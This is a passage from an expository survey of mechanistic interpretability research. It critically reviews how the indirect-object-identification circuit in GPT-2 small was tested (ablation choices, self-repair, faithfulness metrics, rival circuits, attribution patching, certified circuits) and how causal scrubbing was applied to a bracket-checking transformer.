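When Wang and colleagues set everything outside the 26-head circuit to its mean over three-name sentences, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others came within 0.1 of the full model. Leaving out the negative heads probably explains much of this closer match. When only those two heads were removed from the 26-head circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's.

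To test completeness, Wang and colleagues knocked out the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for damaging combinations by adding one head at a time, they found sets that left the circuit and model up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and they could not say what the circuit was missing. The smaller circuit did about as badly under this search, though its gaps were easier to find with the simpler tests.

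The minimality results are positive but weak. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in some setting. For two of the backup heads, the change was only 0.04, and it appeared only after most related heads had been removed. The test counts changes in either direction, and one of the three name movers passed because removing it, after the other two, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

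### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Path patching in the damaged model showed that other heads were now producing the difference, and Wang and colleagues added eight of them to the circuit as backup name movers. They included heads with an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they acknowledged was arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble the name movers. The rest vary more, and one even favours the subject.

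Such compensation for a missing component is called self-repair. Part of it comes from the two negative name movers, which have less to counteract once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to these two heads. The backup heads compensate by attending more to the name, because the name movers' output no longer reduces their attention to it.

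Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 1 and everything else adds 1.5, for a total of 3.5. After the name movers are ablated, the negative heads subtract only 0.2, the backups add 2 and everything else still adds 1.5, for a total of 3.3. The ablation would show a drop of only 0.2, although the name movers had contributed 3.

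A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a component, because it shows only that the model can do the task without it. A large effect remains informative, since it persists despite any repair. Researchers can avoid the problem by freezing later heads, as path patching does, so that they cannot compensate. They can also remove a head and its backups together, but this requires knowing which heads to combine, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method that starts from the known primary heads and looks for their backups. It scores the method by how well it recovers the eight backups found in 2022, so the benchmark depends on the arbitrary cut-off used to identify them.

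Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in another model, Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of general text, and found it for many heads in later layers. The repair was imperfect, so ablating a head usually still had some effect.

Backup heads also complicate the idea of a complete circuit. They contribute little while the model is intact, so an account of its normal operation could omit them. A circuit still needs them to pass the completeness test, which compares the circuit with the model after the same parts have been removed from both.

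### The score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87 per cent comes from one particular way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known works on locating behaviour in transformers and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit while varying the procedure:

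| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate all edges outside the circuit instead of all heads outside it | Much higher |
| Substitute activations from other prompts instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
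| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

The first row matters most. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating heads, which still lets the circuit's heads pass information along connections that are not in the diagram. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, which best matches the stated hypothesis, and got a median score well over 100 per cent. The connections that the diagram omits must therefore, on balance, push the model away from the right answer.

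The last row shows the effect of the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100 per cent. Scoring each prompt first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average 187.5 per cent. Scores on real prompts also varied a lot. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

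Some of these choices change the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with their means over three-name sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose which one. If the activations were replaced with zeros, the circuit would have to supply that information too. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit can't be called right or wrong for a set of prompts until the researcher has specified the ablation. That is a fair reply to someone who compares scores across papers, but it doesn't justify the dependence on name order or on the number of sentences used to compute the means, since neither changes the task.

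### Testing the circuit against chance

A score of 87 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how well an arbitrary set of components would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. The IOI circuit failed all three tests for an ideal circuit.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24 per cent of prompts, well short of half. This agrees with the original result, since a circuit with 87 per cent of the model's average performance should usually do worse than the model.

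The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model still performs better on the prompts where the full model does. If the circuit held all the relevant information, the two performances should be unrelated. Shi and colleagues found a relationship (p = 0.01), so some relevant information lies outside the circuit.

To test whether the circuit was minimal, Shi and colleagues first estimated how much an irrelevant edge matters. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one added edge at a time, and used the resulting changes as a baseline. For several of the circuit's own edges, removal had no clearly larger effect than this baseline. Removing about 20 per cent of the edges had little effect on faithfulness. They used a version of the circuit with 963 edges between heads and MLP layers, so these results bear more on the connections than on the list of 26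 heads.

Two circuits that engineers had written into networks by hand passed all three tests, so the standard can be met in principle. For circuits found in trained models, Shi and colleagues also devised more lenient tests comparing them with random circuits, and the IOI circuit did well on these. It was more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges, presumably because even those usually lack something essential. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But replacing every activation in the model with one from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes.

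### Searching for the worst inputs

Averages can hide failures on particular sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures in a million pairs of sentences, made by combining 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 three-name sentences. For each pair, the researchers ran the circuit on the first sentence, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the second, and measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's. Their measure, the KL divergence, is 0 if the two assign the same probability to every word. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 55 per cent, and 8.83 would mean about 1 in 7,000.

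| Second sentence | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place and object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Same place and object as the first | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

The worst result came from the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model continued with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, and they suspect that other parts of the model become active in such contexts. The pattern is suggestive but incomplete. Of the ten worst pairs, four involve a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and all four kiss pairs use the same sentence about Erica and Justin.

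They defend the free pairing in the first row by arguing that the proposed algorithm never uses the place or the object, so changing them should make no difference. However, the KL divergence compares predictions over the entire vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues only set out to explain the choice between two names. A circuit that outputs "them" may still give Tiffany a higher probability than Sean.

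The matched pairs in the second row are harder to dismiss. In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the subject, usually with high confidence. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, Jacob gives someone a necklace, and the circuit names Jacob as the recipient. These are ordinary sentences from the original task, and the circuit fails at the behavior it is supposed to explain. Such failures are rare, and the median divergence is only 0.42. A million samples can show how rare they are but can't rule out worse ones.

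### When both names occur twice

The algorithm discards repeated names, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John instead did not have this effect. So the explanation correctly predicted a weakness of the model. But the model was still right about three times out of four, which the algorithm does not explain.

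Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind:

| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

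The circuit did far better than the model on sentences that its own algorithm cannot solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-token heads. The ablation therefore cuts off the second "Mary" in the new sentences, so the circuit never receives the information that makes them hard. One of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the circuit.

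They then repeated the path-patching search on the new sentences. It found all 26 heads again with the same connections, plus 10 new connections from the second "Mary" and another 10 if there was a third. With these additions, the circuit reached 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Some S-inhibition heads favour "John" even in the full model. The order of the names also matters, and one of the previous-token heads attends mainly to whichever name came first.

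### What is left of the explanation

The evidence supports a modest version of the location claim, which is that the 26 heads matter for this task and still matter when the sentences change. There is much less evidence that they are the only components that matter. The independence test found relevant information elsewhere, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used automated search to find two circuits for the task that each choose the right name every time but share only 4.1 per cent of their combined edges.

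The claim that the heads' activations carry position and token signals has held up better, partly because nobody has tested it as hard. Miller, Shi, uit de Bos and their co-authors all compared outputs, which give little evidence about what a head's activation represents. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) adds some support. It traced a separate circuit for each prompt, across 15 wordings and both name orders, and found many of the same signals in different circuits.

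In that work, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear clusters according to which name came first, while the wording made little difference. The order of the names is not part of the three-step algorithm. This needn't contradict the account of the S-inhibition heads, because a position signal might well travel differently for the two orders. But the finding suggests that the 2022 circuit combines two circuits, which may be why Miller and colleagues got different scores for each order.

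"Discard the repeated name" is a good summary of the mechanism the model usually uses on the original sentences. It does not describe how the model handles two repeated names, and it leaves out the role of the MLP layers. It is also unclear whether the account carries over to other models. In a brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only some of the heads that directly affect the output attend to the two names.

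Another way to check the mechanism is to compare errors, since a circuit that works as the model does should make the same mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests this on 60,000 IOI prompts. When GPT-2 small has to choose between the two names, it picks the wrong one on 640 of these prompts. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on 98.9 per cent of the prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

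## Repeating circuit discovery under different settings

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time. Many researchers now use programs that score every connection in a model and keep the highest-scoring ones. Since a program can run thousands of times, researchers can repeat a search with other reasonable settings to see whether they get the same circuit. On the task of naming the right person, they often get a different one. How much this should lower our confidence depends on whether the circuits describe different computations or each include only some of the parts that carry out the same computation.

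### Estimating the effect of every edge

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count each connection between heads, MLP layers, input and output. Patching them one at a time takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, so 100 prompts would require about 6.5 million runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The program runs the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score would change if an activation changed slightly. It then calculates:

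estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − original activation)

A single backward pass gives all the gradients. Edge attribution patching applies the formula to edges, using the change in the sending component's output and the gradient at the receiving component's input. The program keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

The formula treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Suppose the output score is the square of an activation, and patching raises that activation from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation rises by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

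*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the part of the network after the patched component. The curvature Zhang and Wang measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They propose adding a second-order term, ½ × curvature × (change in activation)². In the example, this adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and gives the exact answer. For large changes, they split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one.

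They compared the estimates with real patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, naming the right person | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the right person | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
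| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the right person | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the last row, a single correction made the estimate worse because the patch was too large for the approximation.

These errors can change which components end up in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A search that kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. Such misses were rare on this task, as attribution patching recovered 95 per cent of the true top 20. Zhang and Wang also treat a large second-order term, relative to the original estimate, as a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates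 were that far off.

### Averages, noise and cut-offs

Exact measurements would not make the results stable either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers want its average over all prompts of a certain kind, but they can only compute the average over a sample. They then use a cut-off to decide whether each edge belongs in the circuit. With a cut-off of 0.50 and a sampling error of 0.05, edges with true averages of 0.51 and 0.49 could each end up inside or outside the circuit.

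Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that it varied widely from prompt to prompt. Fast estimates such as edge attribution patching added noise. They then tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, redrawing the dataset 100 times, paraphrasing prompts, varying the strength of the corruption and replacing means with medians. Nearly all these changes led to substantially different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

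### One task, 15,840 specifications

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would at least reach the same broad conclusion. The question has a legal background. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation describing "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. The passages Mahale quotes do not mention circuits, but circuit discovery is an obvious candidate for supplying the technical content. A filing based on it would be of little use if a second analyst with the same system and tools would have filed an incompatible one.

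The study used GPT-2 small and the task of naming the right person. Mahale combined different discovery objectives, ablation methods, kinds of corrupted prompt, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan in advance. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the size threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. The losses were uneven, and one of the four metrics accounts for 52 per cent of these 7,561 specifications.

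A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The two statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs of specifications. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5 per cent. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit for filing only if at least 80 per cent of defensible specifications produce it, or 90 or 95 per cent under stricter tolerances. All of the statements fell far below even the 80 per cent threshold.

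The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its combined edges, largely because the circuits vary in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1 per cent with it. Based on the study's size counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47 per cent of pairs, and the overlap in those pairs cannot exceed 4 per cent.

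The controls show how much of the disagreement about statements has the same cause:

| Which pairs are compared | Pairs whose statements differ |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement mentions only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

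Standardising any one choice of method reduces the disagreement only a little, while holding circuit size fixed removes most of it. At a fixed size, the statements still differed in 27 per cent of pairs on average, but the rate varied widely with size. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always produced the same statement, while at every size up to 2,000 edges the statements differed in 34 to 58 per cent of pairs. The disagreement is therefore greatest among circuits small enough to be useful as explanations.

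The last row of the table shows that discovered circuits disagree less than random circuits of the same size, which is evidence that the search picks up something real about the model. Without the control for size, the comparison misleadingly favours random circuits, because large random circuits touch every component and so always yield the same statement.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but not yet run it. The grid includes circuits that few researchers would publish. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest were right on about 51 per cent of prompts, which is what guessing between two names would achieve. Even if the specifications agreed almost perfectly, a filing could still be inaccurate, because they could all share the same error.

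### Searching for rival circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differ from each other. Their method learns an on-off switch for each edge. Training rewards circuits that choose the right name, use few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on every edge it had used. The two resulting circuits, mentioned in the previous section, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each has 100 per cent accuracy. They share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the two combined. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

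They also ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in every run. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every run. Counts like these shrink quickly as the number of runs grows. An edge with a 90 per cent chance of appearing in each run has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in all 20.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid options, not *the* mechanism for the task. In their theoretical explanation, a transformer's output is a sum of many contributions, and different subsets can have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. With tens of thousands of edges, there are many such subsets. A circuit also doesn't need to match the total exactly, as long as the correct name still scores highest.

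One reason to doubt that the pair represents two separate mechanisms in the normal model is that Chen and colleagues set the pruned edges to zero. They did this because activations patched in from other prompts can supply information that the circuit should produce itself. Zeroing the edges makes the circuits' accuracy more impressive, but a model with more than 96 per cent of its edges zeroed is very different from GPT-2 small, and the search may find computations that work only in that altered model.

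The smallest circuit they found may be an example. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. In Wang and colleagues' account, this head is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to and so works against the right answer. In this circuit, the head receives no input that could direct its attention. Presumably it attends to all positions about equally and lowers the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit solves the task because the head works differently in it than in the full model.

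The other reason is that the two circuits are less independent than their overlap suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, even though more than 90 per cent of the other circuit's edges were still in place. Either the other circuit needs some of the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model interferes with it. The first possibility fits their finding that the 11 edges common to all 20 runs reach over 90 per cent accuracy on their own, so a small common core may account for most of the circuits' accuracy.

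Chen and colleagues reply that no such core is indispensable. When they removed the three edges of the smallest circuit from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. When they searched again without these edges, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent on the full task. But when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, they still found sparse and accurate circuits for each. The three edges therefore seem necessary only for a circuit that handles both orders.

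How much circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce, because fewer circuits can meet a stricter target. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4 per cent of its edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### Whether different circuits compute differently

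Low overlap and equal accuracy do not show whether two circuits compute the answer in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such circuits do so on the copying task. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using prompts made of rare tokens, common tokens or a mixture, with three extractions per condition. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from repeated extractions with equally common tokens shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their edges.

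These differences had little effect on how well the circuits worked. Circuits did about as well on data from another extraction as on data from their own. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one frequency range. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the core shared by all conditions, accuracy on other frequency ranges improved by 81 to 97 per cent as much as it did on the edges' own range. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuit's accuracy.

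They also intervened on the full models, without using the discovered circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with rare tokens into one with common tokens, or the reverse. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common tokens.

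A method that never detects different mechanisms would give the same results, so as a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from memory relied on MLP layers. The procedure distinguished the two mechanisms in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 per cent of their edges, compared with 21 per cent for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

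The variation probably comes from edges near the cut-off, as in the example of 0.51 and 0.49. Most of the edges found for only one frequency range ranked too low on a separate measure of importance to be included in a circuit of that size, while the shared edges ranked well within it.

The findings of Bayat Makou and colleagues undermine the inference from different edges to different mechanisms. They are still compatible with rival circuits that overlap little, since many sets of edges can be sufficient for a task even if the model has only one mechanism for it. The two groups' experiments also differed in ways that should affect overlap. Chen and colleagues penalised shared edges, set pruned edges to zero and required the circuit only to choose correctly between two names. Bayat Makou and colleagues used no such penalty, substituted activations from other prompts and selected edges by their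 effect on the model's entire output distribution.

Mahale objects more directly, concluding that the circuits in that study are not functionally interchangeable. If they differed only in their edges, they should get the same prompts right and wrong. But pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the rate their accuracy would produce if their errors were unrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, report agreement of 78 to 93 per cent in all but the smallest model.

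However, these higher figures mostly reflect higher accuracy. Two circuits that are each right 88 per cent of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79 per cent of prompts. At 96 per cent accuracy, they will agree on 92 per cent. The circuits for the copying task had average accuracies in this range, so their agreement is hardly evidence that they make the same mistakes. Mahale's result is also inconclusive, because many circuits in that pool could barely do the task and errors can also come from the activations that replace the pruned edges.

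The evidence for a single mechanism therefore comes from the transfer tests, the swapped activations and the control, and it is fairly strong for copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on subject-verb agreement with similar results, but did not study the task of naming the right person. For that task, it is still unclear whether the rival circuits are fragments of one mechanism, separate mechanisms or products of zero ablation.

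### Guarantees against changes in the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove some of this instability. Their method can be added to any search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example at random with a fixed probability. They use 1,000 of these datasets.
2. Run the search on each one and count how often it selects each component or edge.
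3. Include an edge if the search selects it in more than, say, 95 per cent of runs, and exclude it if the search leaves it out in more than 95 per cent. Otherwise, abstain.

They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the decisions to include or exclude hold for every dataset within a certain number of edits, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example. With a threshold of τ and a deletion probability of p, this number is log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, it is 1. Raising p to 0.9 increases it to 5 but leaves each search with only about a tenth of the data.

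In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for naming the right person reached 100 per cent accuracy with 12.9 per cent of the model's edges, while the ordinary search needed 30 per cent. On a task that requires naming a later year, the certified circuit needed 1 per cent and the ordinary search 4 per cent. Leaving out unstable edges thus made the circuits smaller without reducing accuracy.

The guarantee does not cover edges on which the method abstained, so an edit to the dataset could still add one of them to the circuit. It also covers only changes to the dataset, whereas Mahale also varied the metric, the ablation and the size threshold. If the search makes the same mistake on every subsample, the certified circuit will include that mistake. For example, if attribution patching consistently underestimates a head's importance, the certified circuit will omit that head. Anani and colleagues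 prove that the selection is stable, which does not establish their claim that the circuits "provably reflect the concept". Elsewhere they warn that readers could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

### How many tests a fidelity claim needs

Once researchers have a circuit, they can calculate how precisely a given number of tests measures its score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats each test as a random draw of a prompt and an intervention that yields a score between 0 and 1. In activation patching, the score can be the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores. The tests are used to estimate the average score over all the prompts and interventions that the researcher has declared relevant.

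If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard bound gives the number required for a margin of error ε with an error probability of δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The numerator is ln(40) ≈ 3.689 and the denominator is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, so n must be at least 737.8, which rounds up to 738 tests. If the average score is 0.90, the researcher can report an interval from 0.85 to 0.95. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests, about 2,950.

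This calculation is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each extra look is another chance for a random fluctuation to produce a favourable interval. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version divides the 5 per cent error probability among all possible stopping points. After 738 tests its margin is about 0.11, and reaching 0.05 takes roughly 4,170 tests. Scores often vary little, and a version that makes use of this cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in the experiments.

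Asiaee applied this to five circuits for naming the right person, each with 3 to 13 heads. Restoring their clean activations recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the clean behaviour on average. With the efficient method, about 100 tests per circuit were enough to establish that it recovered at least 90 per cent. These measurements are reliable, but they don't help much in choosing between the circuits. Three name movers alone recovered 96 per cent, probably because their clean activations already contain the results of earlier heads.

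The intervals also apply only to the kind of intervention tested. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one compressed version matched the original in 99 per cent of tests when each internal value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped with its value on another image. When the chance was 50 per cent, it matched in only 69 per cent. And because the intervals estimate an average, the circuit can fail on some prompts even when the interval is narrow.

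Asiaee notes that the method addresses estimation, not identification, which is the question of whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. A confidence interval measures the uncertainty from testing a limited number of cases, but it does not account for the possibility that another explanation would score just as well. Such ties are common in networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate. For example, the circuits with and without the cancelling components P and Q from the first section both have a faithfulness of 1, and more tests would only narrow the interval around that score for each.

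## Resampling tests of a bracket-checking network

Two explanations that assign different meanings to the same heads get the same faithfulness score, because the score doesn't test what information a circuit's components carry. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test claims about that information. If an explanation is right that an activation represents only a certain fact about the input, then replacing the activation with its value on any other input for which the fact also holds should not affect performance. The paper's algorithm makes all the replacements an explanation permits at the same time.

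### The network and the hypothesis

The main example is a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a closing partner after it. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. From earlier work, the researchers believed that it combines two tests:

- The count test: the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
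- The depth test: reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones.

The string "())(" passes only the count test and "()))" passes only the depth test. Balanced strings such as "(())" pass both.

In the proposed mechanism, head 0.0 (the first head of the first layer, counting from zero) computes at each position the proportion of opening brackets from there to the end. MLP layers turn these proportions into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the start of the sequence, where the network produces its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the depth test.

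### Which replacements the hypothesis permits

The simplest version of the hypothesis covers only the last step, the information that the three heads deliver. Causal scrubbing tests it as follows:

1. Pick a random reference string and note the correct answer for it.
2. For each of the three heads, pick a random string that agrees with the reference string on the test whose result the head supposedly carries. Use the head's output on that string.
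3. For everything that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use activations from another random string.
4. Compute the network's answer from this mixture and compare it with the correct answer for the reference string.

If the reference string is "(())", the replacements might look like this:

| Part of the network | Must agree with "(())" on | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Count test | ")()(" |
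| Head 2.0 | Count test | "()" |
| Head 2.1 | Depth test | "()))" |
| Everything else | Nothing | "((()" |

None of these activations comes from "(())", and two of the three strings used for the heads are unbalanced. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced". A more detailed hypothesis also specifies where each head gets its information. The algorithm then repeats steps 2 and 3 for each head's inputs, and continues back to the brackets.

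Ordinary ablation replaces only what lies outside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of how to compare networks with simpler algorithms, notes that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. The replacements inside the circuit allow causal scrubbing to test claims about what the circuit's parts represent.

### How the hypothesis fared

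The researchers measured performance by the network's loss, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct answer. The intact network has a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling its answers among the strings raises the loss to 4.30. A loss of 0.0003 counts as 100 per cent of performance recovered and a loss of 4.30 as 0 per cent, so a loss of 0.52 gives about 1 − 0.52 / 4.30, or 88 per cent.

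| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the depth test | 0.52 | 88% |
| B. As A, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| C. As B, and specifies the inputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.55 | 88% |
| D. As B, and specifies the input of head 2.1 at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| E. As D, with a corrected version of the proportion | 0.68 | 84% |
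| F. C and E combined | 1.22 | 72% |

Under hypothesis A, the scrubbed network was biased against answering "balanced". Its loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The replacement ")()(" in the example shows why. It has equal numbers of both brackets, but it starts with a closing one, so head 2.0 treats it as unbalanced. Hypothesis B does not permit this replacement for a balanced reference string, and the loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65. The researchers already suspected that the heads made this extra check. They note that the 88 per cent figure alone would not have revealed that anything was missing.

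The step from D to E corrects a similar simplification. Head 0.0 attends mostly to the brackets from its own position onwards, but also a little to earlier ones, so it doesn't compute exactly the proportion in the original hypothesis. By looking for replacements that caused high losses, the researchers also found that the marker at the end of the string carries information about the last bracket, which they added to the hypothesis.

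The scores are less impressive than they look, and are useful mainly for comparing hypotheses. Only 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of 0.573, or 87 per cent on the scale in the table. Hypothesis F, the most complete account of the network, does worse. The researchers acknowledged the problem but argued that the comparison is harsh, because the scrubbed network stays very confident and so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They have a point, as hypothesis F still gives the right answer for 82 per cent of strings, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

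In one such comparison, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its output on a random string, and the network still recovered 84 per cent. Hypothesis C's claim about what head 0.0 passes to those heads therefore accounts for only 4 of the 88 points.

### Induction heads

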